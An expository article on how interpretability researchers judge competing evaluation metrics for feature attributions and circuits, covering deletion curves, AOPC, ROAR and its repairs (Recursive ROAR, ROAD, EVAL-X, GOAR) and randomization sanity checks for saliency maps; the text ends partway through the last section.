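# How interpretability research settles disputes between competing evaluation metrics

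## What interpretability metrics measure and why they are hard to check

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes. A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, and an automatic training process sets the constants in these operations, called weights. A person with a copy of the network can read every weight and still not see why the network labelled one photograph "dog" and another "wolf". Researchers have built dozens of methods to explain such outputs. The methods often give different answers for the same network and input, so researchers also build metrics to score the explanations. The metrics also give conflicting results, so researchers have to decide which metric to trust.

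### Attributions and circuits

Many of these methods produce a feature attribution, which gives each part of an input a score for how much it mattered to the output. Suppose a toy classifier takes three pixels with brightness a, b and c, and computes a class score of 3a + b − 2c. For an image with a = 1, b = 5 and c = 0, the score is 8. Pixel a has the largest weight, so a small change to it moves the score fastest, but pixel b contributes the most to the score, 5 of the 8 points. Either pixel could correctly be said to matter most, so "how much it mattered" needs a definition even when nothing in the model is hidden. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) points out in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* that some published evaluations took the weights of a simple model as the correct explanation, while another took weight times input.

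For images, researchers usually draw the attribution as a heatmap over the pixels, called a saliency map. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the gradient method to image classifiers. This method extends the "by weight" answer to deep networks by computing how fast the class score changes with each pixel and plotting the size of that rate.

A known flaw of the gradient is that it can give no credit to an input that changed the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a one-variable network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although moving x from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1. The paper's alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a neutral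 baseline input (such as a black image) to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the distance between them. In this example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on half of the path and 0 on the other half, so the average is one half. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives x its full credit of 1.

Three other methods change the backward pass from the output to the pixels. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which follows the gradient computation but also discards negative signals at the network's rectifier units (units that output zero for any negative input). This produces sharper pictures. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) treats the output score as "relevance" and divides it among the neurons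 one layer down, for instance in proportion to what each fed in. It repeats this down to the pixels, keeping the total the same at every layer. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works at a coarser scale. It takes the pattern detectors of the last convolutional layer, which still preserve location in the image, weights each by its average gradient, adds them up and keeps the positive part. The heatmap is blurry, but it differs between "cat" and "dog" on a picture containing both. Multiplying it by the guided backpropagation map gives Guided Grad-CAM, which restores the fine detail.

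Unlike attributions, which concern the input, some explanations make claims about a network's internal components. The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The paper proposes that the model finds the names, drops the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. It assigns these steps to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Some heads detect the repeated name, some steer attention away from it, and some copy the remaining name to the output. A subset of components said to produce one behavior is called a circuit. To test this circuit, Wang and colleagues used ablation, the removal or replacement of parts of a network.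 They overwrote the heads outside the circuit with average values and checked whether the rest could still do the task.

### The missing answer key

Grading a classifier is easy because the examiner has correct labels that the classifier never received. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that the usual tests of explanations use no such privileged information. In general, they cannot, because if someone already had the true explanation of a network's output, nobody would need a method for finding one. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this a chicken-egg problem.

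Researchers have tried several substitutes for the answer key. One is to ask people to outline the object in each photograph and then measure how much of the saliency map falls inside the outline. But a network may recognize a butterfly partly by the leaf it sits on, and this test would then penalize a map for correctly marking the leaf. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label in the world from the features that influence the model's prediction. Explanations have to be graded against the features that influence the prediction, because an accurate explanation of a bad model includes the model's bad reasons.

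*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) used published expert analyses of circuits as reference answers to grade an AI system that writes explanations of circuit components. Some of the mismatches counted against the experts. For example, earlier researchers had labelled one attention head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before. Over 150 ordinary text samples, the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. There may not even be a single correct explanation to use as a reference. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that one prediction can have many competing and contradictory explanations.

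### Faithful or plausible, reliable or valid

When no correct explanation is known, people can still judge whether an explanation looks right, but *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that this measures plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to a person, rather than faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model does. The paper argues that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Confusing the two can do harm, since a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of why a model rated a defendant likely to reoffend is arguably worse off than a judge with no explanation.

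Usefulness does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, but the highlights would still give a false account of which words the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg also thought perfect faithfulness was unattainable, because any explanation simplifies, and argued for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. Their vocabulary is still in use, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both their distinction and their graded view of faithfulness.

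A metric is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed these ideas from psychological testing. One of their reliability checks is whether a metric ranks saliency methods in the same order from one image to the next. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means the ranking is the same on every image, and 0 means the rankings agree no better than chance. They had no such measure for validity, because a true test would need the correct saliency maps, which are what the methods are meant to estimate. But a metric must be reliable to be valid, so if its results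 are inconsistent, its validity is also in doubt.

### What a bad score refutes

An explanation is worth testing only if it could fail. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) call a claim falsifiable if a targeted test or intervention could in principle prove it wrong. For a claim about a network's internals, they want a stable component, a predictable effect of intervening on it, and criteria for success or failure. Their example is a neuron in a translation model that is active whenever a sentence mentions a doctor, in a data set where all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. "This neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" fit the data equally well, but only one implies that the model is biased. Both claims are falsifiable, because a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job can distinguish between them.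 Researchers disagree about how many of the field's claims meet this standard.

A claim that is falsifiable in principle can still be hard to test in practice, for a reason the French physicist Pierre Duhem described at the turn of the twentieth century. Every prediction depends on assumptions about the instruments and the surroundings as well as on the hypothesis, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of these is wrong, but not which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two classic examples. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune. They also proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, but Vulcan doesn't exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

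Attribution metrics run into this all the time. Akhavan Rahnama discusses a photograph of an indigo bunting, a small blue bird. Suppose that an attribution method marks the bird's body as important. A tester blanks out the body, expecting the classifier to lose the bird (the deletion curve repeats this step by step, most important parts first), and the classifier still answers "bird". There are at least four places to put the blame:

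- The explanation may be wrong, because the network relied on the branches and the sky.
- The metric may be wrong. It equates importance with the drop after removal, and there will be little drop if the head and tail are enough for the network by themselves.
- The replacement value may be wrong: a uniform patch in the shape of a bird still has the outline of a bird.
- The model may be at fault, since the doctored picture resembles nothing in its training data and its answer there may be confident nonsense.

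Akhavan Rahnama blames the model, but assumes that the attribution was correct, which is the point in question. A metric can also rate a poor attribution map highly. Sundararajan and colleagues noted that the model's score may drop after a deletion because the damaged image is strange, even if the deleted pixels were unimportant. They could not think of an empirical test that could separate artifacts of the altered data, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving attribution method.

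Ablation tests of circuits are also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that setting an attention head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on its average value. They also found backup heads that copy the name only when the usual heads are ablated, so the ablated network works somewhat differently from the intact one.

Testing is still useful. *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (2018), a study of the discovery of the Higgs boson, describes how particle physicists test auxiliary assumptions separately, under many conditions, some of them long before the main experiment. *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) adopts the philosopher Imre Lakatos's rule that changing an auxiliary assumption to save a hypothesis is legitimate if the change adds content that evidence can support. In the case of the bunting, someone who blames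 the uniform patch should be willing to predict that a different filling will make the classifier stop recognizing the bird, which can then be tested, rather than just call the test unfair.

### Five ways to decide between metrics

When two metrics rank the same explanations differently, researchers have five main ways to argue that one of them deserves more trust.

Researchers can plant a ground truth by constructing data or a model so that the correct explanation is known in advance. This comes closest to an answer key, but a model trained on constructed data may not use the features that the data set's designers intended. Akhavan Rahnama shows a synthetic data set whose ground truth labels a feature irrelevant although the trained network uses it to separate the classes, so an explanation that correctly reported this would score lower. The method is also limited to the kinds of explanation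 that researchers know how to plant.

An easier way to check a metric is to include a control that should score poorly. Tomsett and colleagues included an edge detector among their saliency methods. It traces the outlines in a photograph without using the network, yet its maps look much like those of several real methods. If a metric rates the edge detector as highly as the real methods, the metric or the methods are flawed. A low rating for the edge detector is much weaker evidence that the metric works, since the metric may still accept other useless explanations.

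Researchers can check whether metrics agree without having any cases known to be good or bad. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) correlates the rankings that different metrics produce to see which metrics are redundant and which measure different things. Agreement is weak evidence of validity, because metrics that all blank out pixels in the same way can share the same mistake. When metrics disagree, the correlation does not show which one is wrong.

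Some researchers turn to mathematics. Sundararajan and colleagues gave up on empirical tests and wrote down axioms that an attribution method should satisfy, such as giving no credit to a variable that the function ignores. They then proved that integrated gradients is the only method in its family that treats interchangeable variables alike. This proof settles the question only for people who accept the axioms and the choice of family. When the function is min(x, y), the smaller of two numbers, with x = 1, y = 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x, while a rival method from economics splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective. Axioms can also be too easy to satisfy. Tomsett and colleagues mention that a map giving every pixel the same relevance satisfies several of those in use.

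The last way is to use the explanations for a practical task. *Position* (2024), a paper on the purpose of explanations, argues that a method is good if it brings a measurable benefit. The imaginary punctuation highlighter would pass that test if the benefit were better decisions by users. Repairing the model is a harder test, because a correct explanation of why a network makes an error should let someone remove the error by changing its cause. Lee and colleagues collect a few such successes, but they also report that adjusting a supposed feature often works on some inputs and fails or has unintended effects on others.

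## Deletion curves and ROAR, 2015 to 2022

Pixel flipping was an early form of the deletion test. Bach and colleagues used it in 2015 on black-and-white images of handwritten digits, switching pixels from one color to the other. In one experiment, they used layer-wise relevance propagation to find the pixels of a 3 that were evidence against an 8, and flipped those first. Partway through, the classifier labeled the image an 8. When they tried to turn a 4 into a 9, the flips produced a noisy blob on top of a stick, and the score for 9 rose only moderately.

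### From flipped pixels to curves

Pixels in a color photograph have no opposite state, so Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, overwrote small regions with random colors instead. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the squares by the heatmap. Then they overwrote the top-ranked square, recorded the score of the predicted class, overwrote the next square, and so on. Their metric is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

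AOPC = average over images of [ (f(x₀) − f(x₀)) + (f(x₀) − f(x₁)) + … + (f(x₀) − f(x_L)) ] / (L + 1)

Here f is the class score, x₀ is the intact image, x₁ is the image with one square overwritten, and L is the total number of squares overwritten. The first term is always zero. If the heatmap ranks the important squares highest, the score falls early, so the later terms and the AOPC are large. Researchers call overwriting from the top of the ranking "most relevant first". In the reverse order, "least relevant first", a good map should keep the score high for as long as possible.

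Samek and colleagues ran the test on 5,040 images from each of three photograph collections, overwriting 100 squares (15.7% of each image) and using a random order as a control. Layer-wise relevance propagation had the highest AOPC on all three. Deconvolution, an older method that also discards negative signals on the way back to the pixels, came second, and the gradient came last. On one collection the gradient did worse than the random order. Samek and colleagues explained that the classifier had been trained on a different collection, so its local slopes were unreliable on these images. But a photograph with a hundred squares of colored noise is also unlike anything in the training data, so the same doubt applies to the test. Several members of the team had also invented layer-wise relevance propagation. They argued that the test did not favor it, because the test does not depend on the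 method's rule of keeping total relevance constant.

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) turned the curve into two scores. The deletion score is the area under the curve of class probability against the fraction of pixels removed, most important first, so a low score is good. The insertion score is the area under the matching curve as pixels are restored, in the same order, to a blurred copy of the image, so a high score is good. The paper's attribution method, also called RISE, covers the image with thousands of random masks and rates each pixel by the average class probability when that pixel is visible. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 against 0.123 for Grad-CAM, and an insertion score of 0.727 against 0.677. The deletion test somewhat favors RISE, because RISE also finds important pixels by obscuring parts of the image.

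### The choice of replacement

All of these scores depend on what the tester puts in place of a deleted pixel. The toy classifier from the previous section, with a class score of 3a + b − 2c, shows this. Suppose an image has brightness a = 4, b = 10 and c = 0, where 0 is black, so its score is 22. Map A ranks pixel a first and b second, and Map B ranks b first and a second. The tester deletes two pixels, replacing them with either black or a gray of brightness 4.

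| Replacement (invented numbers) | Map | Score at start | After one deletion | After two deletions | AOPC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | A | 22 | 10 | 0 | 11.3 |
| Black | B | 22 | 12 | 0 | 10.7 |
| Gray | A | 22 | 22 | 16 | 2.0 |
| Gray | B | 22 | 16 | 16 | 4.0 |

Map A wins when deletion turns pixels black, and Map B wins when it turns them gray, because pixel a was already that shade of gray and deleting it changes nothing. Both results are arithmetically correct, but they measure the effects of different changes to the image.

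Petsiuk and colleagues chose their replacements for practical reasons. When they revealed pixels on a plain canvas, the shape of the revealed region could be misleading. An oval patch, for example, might look like a balloon. A blurred canvas reduces this problem, and it also gave every method a higher insertion score. They did not use blur for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, a 2022 paper that calls AOPC the most widely used faithfulness metric, notes that results on text can likewise depend on whether the tester deletes a word or replaces it with a blank token, and it reports both versions.

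Deletion and insertion can also favor different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion. The paper argues for deletion because its early steps stay close to a real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary canvas. It also presents an attribution method that does best on deletion. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) makes a similar argument and reports insertion only in an appendix, where RISE beats the paper's own method by 0.546 to 0.370 in one comparison. The argument for deletion may be sound, but researchers who introduce a new method have an interest in which metric is used to judge it.

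### Removing and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how far accuracy can fall just because damaged images are unlike those the network was trained on, the problem that Sundararajan and colleagues had pointed out. They randomly blanked out 90% of the pixels in images from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. The accuracy of a network trained on clean images fell from 76.68% to about 0.5%, but a new network trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images was therefore still there, but the original network could not use it.

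Their solution was to retrain the network after every round of deletion, which they called ROAR, for "Remove And Retrain". It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the original images, and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In every image, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the average color of the data set. Make further copies of the data with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
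3. Train new networks from random starting weights on each damaged training set.
4. Measure their accuracy on the matching damaged test set. The further it falls, the better the attribution method.
5. Compare the result with two controls that ignore the network, a random ranking and an edge detector.

Because the new network has seen blank pixels throughout its training, it can learn that they carry no information.

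Hooker and colleagues first tried this on an artificial problem with a known answer. Each example is a list x of 16 numbers:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

Hooker and colleagues tested feature deletion on a synthetic dataset in which the label depends only on whether a random number is positive. Only four of the 16 features contain any information about that number. All 16 also contain noise, some of it from a shared source that affects them in different proportions. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 features without signal at the top. When the researchers deleted features in that order from a fixed linear model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. When they retrained the model after deleting features, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and the four informative ones began to disappear.

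The main experiment covered 18 attribution methods on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). Hooker and colleagues built 540 damaged data sets, including those for a variant that kept the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, and trained five ResNet-50 networks for each condition. None of the three basic methods (the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) beat the random ranking on any data set at any level of deletion, and they did no better than the edge detector. All three had appeared to work when tested without retraining.

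The other methods mostly combined maps. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from several noisy copies of the image, did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, both did far better than random, whichever basic method supplied the maps. Squaring a single map helped only slightly. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well, but they noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

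The variant that kept the top-ranked pixels separated the methods poorly. All the basic and combined methods landed close together.

### A test of the model or of the data

As Hooker and colleagues acknowledged, ROAR has an obvious weakness because the retrained network it tests is not the network that the attribution explains. They argued that if accuracy falls after retraining, the deleted inputs were very probably informative to the original network too.

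The toy problem from Hooker and colleagues shows that a model can rely on features that don't predict the label by themselves. Suppose that one feature records signal plus noise and another records only the noise. A model can recover the signal by subtracting the second feature from the first, so deleting the noise feature ruins its prediction. The linear model in the toy problem likewise gives weight to the 12 features without signal because they help to cancel the noise η. Deleting those features lowers its accuracy, but a retrained model can cancel the noise using the four remaining features. So the ranking that Hooker and colleagues call the worst possible is the worst for measuring information about the label, but not necessarily for measuring what the original model uses.

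How much this matters depends on what the attribution is for. A biologist who wants to know which parts of a photograph distinguish two species may only need a test of the data. Someone who wants to know why a particular network denied a loan needs a test of that network, which ROAR does not provide. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that their version of ROAR evaluates a model architecture rather than a specific trained model.

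### Redundant words

Retraining also makes it harder to recognize a correct attribution when several clues support the same prediction. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a review that reads "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a model relies on "great", a faithful attribution marks that word. But when a tester masks it and retrains, the new model uses "liked" instead, so accuracy stays high and the attribution gets no credit. Hooker and colleagues knew of this problem and hoped that measuring at many levels of deletion would reveal it as a sudden drop in accuracy.

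As a remedy, Madsen and colleagues propose Recursive ROAR, which recomputes the attributions after each retraining. Once "great" is gone and the retrained model relies on "liked", a faithful method should mark "liked", and the next round removes it. They tested this on Hooker and colleagues' toy problem, using a linear model's weights as the attribution. Recursive ROAR gave the same curve as removing features in the correct order, and ordinary ROAR did worse.

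Madsen and colleagues then tested four attribution methods on eight text data sets, masking another 10% of the words in each round. The models were an older recurrent network with attention weights and RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. They scored each method by taking the area between its curve and the curve for random masking, then dividing by the area that would result if performance fell to its floor at once. A score of zero means the method did no better than random masking. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, integrated gradients scored 56.7% with RoBERTa and −13.9% with the recurrent network. Madsen and colleagues concluded that no method is the most faithful in general and that researchers have to test each combination of task and model. The recursion mattered most for long hospital records with many repetitions, where the gradient method passed the test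 only in the recursive version.

Recursive ROAR moves even further from the original model because each round computes attributions for a newly retrained one. It also requires a lot of computation. Madsen and colleagues considered it impractical for large language models, which are hard to retrain repeatedly, and for attribution methods too slow to run on every example.

### Masks that give away the answer

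Retraining also creates a new source of error. For example, a network might be trained to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A perfect attribution marks the object, and the tester blanks it out. The retrained network can still answer correctly from the position of the blank patch, so ROAR would give the attribution a very poor score.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues devised this example in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) and showed that the problem is large on real images. They trained a network to classify images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, using only the masks, the black-and-white patterns that show which pixels an attribution method removed. The network reached almost 80% accuracy on one method's masks, compared with 85% on the full images.

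They describe the error in terms of mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the damaged image, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what ROAR is supposed to measure. The second is the information about the class in the shape of the mask. The third term can cancel the second only if the mask is hard to recover from the damaged image. With a flat fill color the mask is easy to recover, so the third term is close to zero and hardly offsets the class information leaked by the mask.

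In text, the leak can raise accuracy. Madsen and colleagues describe a sentiment task in which the attribution marks "bad" in negative reviews. After masking, the word remains only in positive reviews, so it becomes a sign of a positive label. They argue that such leakage can make an attribution look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful. A random mask leaks nothing, so leakage puts every real method at a disadvantage against the random control. This may be another reason the basic methods did so badly in Hooker and colleagues' experiment.

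Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found the extreme case in methods that train one network to select pixels and another to classify from the selection. One such method, L2X, identified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from one pixel per image, because the selecting network encoded the digit in the pixel's position. The model that ROAR retrains could learn the same code.

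Their alternative, EVAL-X, trains one evaluator on images in which every pixel has a 50% chance of being hidden, regardless of the picture. These masks contain no information about the class, so the evaluator cannot learn to infer the class from which pixels are hidden. They prove that an ideally trained evaluator gives the correct class probabilities for any set of visible pixels. A real evaluator, however, is trained mostly on images with about half their pixels visible. The digit images have 784 pixels, and almost all the random masks leave between 350 and 434 visible. An attribution that selects ten pixels is far outside that range, so the problem of unfamiliar inputs can return. The evaluator is also a different model from the one being explained.

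Rong and colleagues kept the deletion test but changed how deleted pixels are filled in. Their metric, ROAD ("Remove And Debias"), replaces each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbors, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbor and 1/12 for each diagonal one. When some of those neighbors are also deleted, ROAD solves for all the missing pixels together as a system of linear equations. It then adds a little noise. A second network trained to find the replaced pixels does much worse with this method than when the pixels are filled with a flat color.

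With a flat color, Rong and colleagues found no correlation (−0.01) between the rankings of eight attribution methods under the most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first orders. With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. The new filling also raised the correlation between rankings with and without retraining from 0.15 to 0.84 in the most-relevant-first order. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

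The new filling also reversed some rankings. Among the four variants of integrated gradients in the most-relevant-first test, the SmoothGrad version ranked last with a flat color and first with the new filling. The squared version, one of the winners in the study by Hooker and colleagues, came third.

ROAD works only on images, because it relies on neighboring pixels being similar. It skips the retraining and again tests the original network, which answers the first objection to ROAR, but the tester has to trust that the network processes the filled-in images as it would normal ones. Most of the evidence for ROAD is that its results are consistent, which supports its reliability more than its validity.

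### The advantage of smooth maps

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias that ROAD shares with ROAR. They deleted either scattered pixels or a single rectangle of the same total area from bird photographs, at random and without using any information about the network. With half of the area deleted, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy after scattered deletion and 28% after rectangular deletion. At 90% deletion, the figures were 62% and 5%. Neighboring pixels resemble each other, so a network can guess a missing pixel from those around it, but deleting a large rectangle removes the surrounding pixels too.

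This suggested that a map could improve its ROAR score just by being smoother. Song and colleagues took finished attribution maps and either blurred them or replaced each value with the largest one nearby. Neither step uses the network or the image, so neither can add information about how the network works. On three data sets, smoothing improved the ROAR score in 74 or 76 of 81 comparisons, depending on the type of smoothing. It improved the ROAD score about as often, in 76 or 78 of 81. Grad-CAM was an exception, probably because its maps are already coarse. Across the unprocessed maps, a linear fit to smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

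The blurring result can also be explained without assuming a flaw in ROAR. Smoothing a noisy measurement adds no information, but it often brings the measurement closer to the truth, so the blurred maps may have been better guides to the regions that mattered. The rectangles are harder to explain this way, since a random rectangle contains no information about which regions matter. They also weaken the comparison with random rankings, because a method can beat scattered random pixels and still lose to a random rectangle. The success of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared becomes less impressive too, given that Hooker and colleagues saw these methods remove whole objects. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps next to the ROAR scores rather than abandoning the metric.

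### Moving the image instead of deleting pixels

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, argue that the problem is deletion itself. Each pixel is either deleted or left intact, and a retrained network can use even a few informative pixels that remain. They demonstrate this with two classes of points in 64 dimensions, one centered on +1 in every coordinate and the other on −1. Every coordinate separates the classes, so accuracy falls only when nearly all of them are deleted, and the order of deletion hardly matters. When they mixed increasing amounts of noise into a correct attribution, its score did not change under either ROAR or a retrained version of ROAD.

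GOAR treats the attribution as a direction in image space and shifts each image a certain distance the opposite way. The shifted image usually looks unnatural, and a retrained network could learn to recognize the unnatural patterns, which would be another leak. To prevent this, GOAR adds noise and then uses a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise) to make the image plausible again. It then retrains the classifier and counts the images the classifier has misclassified at any point so far, since an image pushed far enough can become recognizable again.

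Park and colleagues compared the metrics' results with known answers from simple, interpretable models. On Heloc, a tabular data set, GOAR's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with how well the attributions matched the most important features of the reference. The correlation was −0.63 for ROAR and −0.52 for EVAL-X, so those two metrics tended to give higher scores to worse attributions. The comparison may favor GOAR, though, because the plain gradient is correct by definition when the reference consists of a linear model's weights, and GOAR's test, which moves the input along the attribution, also suits the gradient. In their other experiments, the gradient and SmoothGrad consistently scored highest on GOAR, although both had failed to beat random guessing in the study by Hooker and colleagues.

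GOAR needs a working diffusion model for every type of data and still requires retraining. Processing CIFAR-10 once took three to four minutes on a single graphics card, and the diffusion model may fail to remove unnatural patterns that are broad and smooth. GOAR also tests something different from pixel deletion. Park and colleagues concede that deleting pixels is acceptable when the aim is to rank individual pixels, though they maintain that it cannot separate good rankings from mediocre ones. Heatmaps such as Grad-CAM's mark where the evidence lies but do not specify how the colors should change, so it is unclear what moving the image "along" the map would mean.

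### What researchers still reported in 2025 and 2026

The older scores remained in use despite these objections. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) describes insertion and deletion as widely used and trains classifiers so that their explanations score well on both. It also notes that some studies stop after inserting or deleting 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, while most continue through all of them, so scores with the same name are not always comparable.

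AOPC was still a current criterion in 2026, when *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* analyzed it alongside other criteria. The paper's formula for AOPC includes the rule for replacing deleted regions. Under that definition, AOPC with random colors and AOPC with black squares are different measures, as the invented example above suggests.

Researchers also continued to use ROAR. In a 2026 workshop version of their paper, Song and colleagues call it widely used and cite a 2025 study that applied it to vision transformers, a type of image network. They also test ROAD, so they evidently considered it worth criticizing. Of the other repairs, they mention GOAR only as an earlier criticism of ROAR, and they cite neither EVAL-X nor Recursive ROAR. One paper's references are weak evidence of what a whole field does, but they fit a pattern in which the original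 metrics stayed in use longer than most of their proposed replacements.

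## Randomization tests for saliency maps, 2018 to 2024

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers and leaves the image intact, whereas deletion curves and ROAR alter the image. A saliency map should explain the particular trained network, so it should change with the weights. A map that stays the same cannot have depended on what the network learned.

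### Random weights and random labels

In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights in the top layer of a trained image classifier, the layer nearest the output, with random numbers. They recomputed the saliency map for the same image, randomized the next layer down, and continued until no learned weights remained. With Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps. Randomizing one layer at a time and leaving the others intact gave similar results.

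The toy classifier from the earlier sections, with a class score of 3a + b − 2c, shows how a gradient map should change when the weights are randomized. Its original map is (3, 1, −2). If random weights turn the score into −a + 2b + 0.5c, the map becomes (−1, 2, 0.5), and the pixel with the largest value changes from a to b. An edge detector would produce the same output in both cases.

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess the labels of new images. The researchers then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the maps were the same, they could not have explained how the images relate to their true labels.

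They compared maps using four measures. The first two are Spearman's rank correlation, computed once with the signs of the attributions and once with absolute values, which treat evidence for and against a class alike. This correlation is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two pictures patch by patch. The fourth correlates the directions of the edges in the two maps. To calibrate the measures, they compared real maps with random noise and got values close to 0 on all four, so a high value meant real similarity.

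The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed whichever layers were randomized. For a network that estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray, the guided backpropagation map looked the same as the map from a copy with entirely random weights. Grad-CAM's result depended on the measure, though. On SSIM, its curve for Inception v3 was among the highest, along with those of the two methods that failed.

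The failing methods' maps also looked the most like the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues showed how this can happen in a network with a single convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby rectifier units are active. The same units are active across a patch of plain sky, so the gradient is constant there. At the edge of an object, the pattern of active units changes, and so does the gradient. A network with random weights can therefore produce a map that traces the outline of a bird, and a viewer who expects a bird may accept the map as an explanation.

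Passing the test is only weak evidence that a method works. The gradient passed, but in experiments by Hooker and colleagues it did no better than a random ranking of pixels. Adebayo and colleagues presented their tests as checks to run before using a method, and hoped they would lead to more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

### Signs and black pixels

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The rank correlation of its signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the correlation of absolute values stayed high, and the bird in the test image remained recognizable. Adebayo and colleagues reported both correlations after an argument earlier in 2018 over their workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, which had claimed that random and trained networks produce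 similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied that the similarity came from two choices in the analysis.

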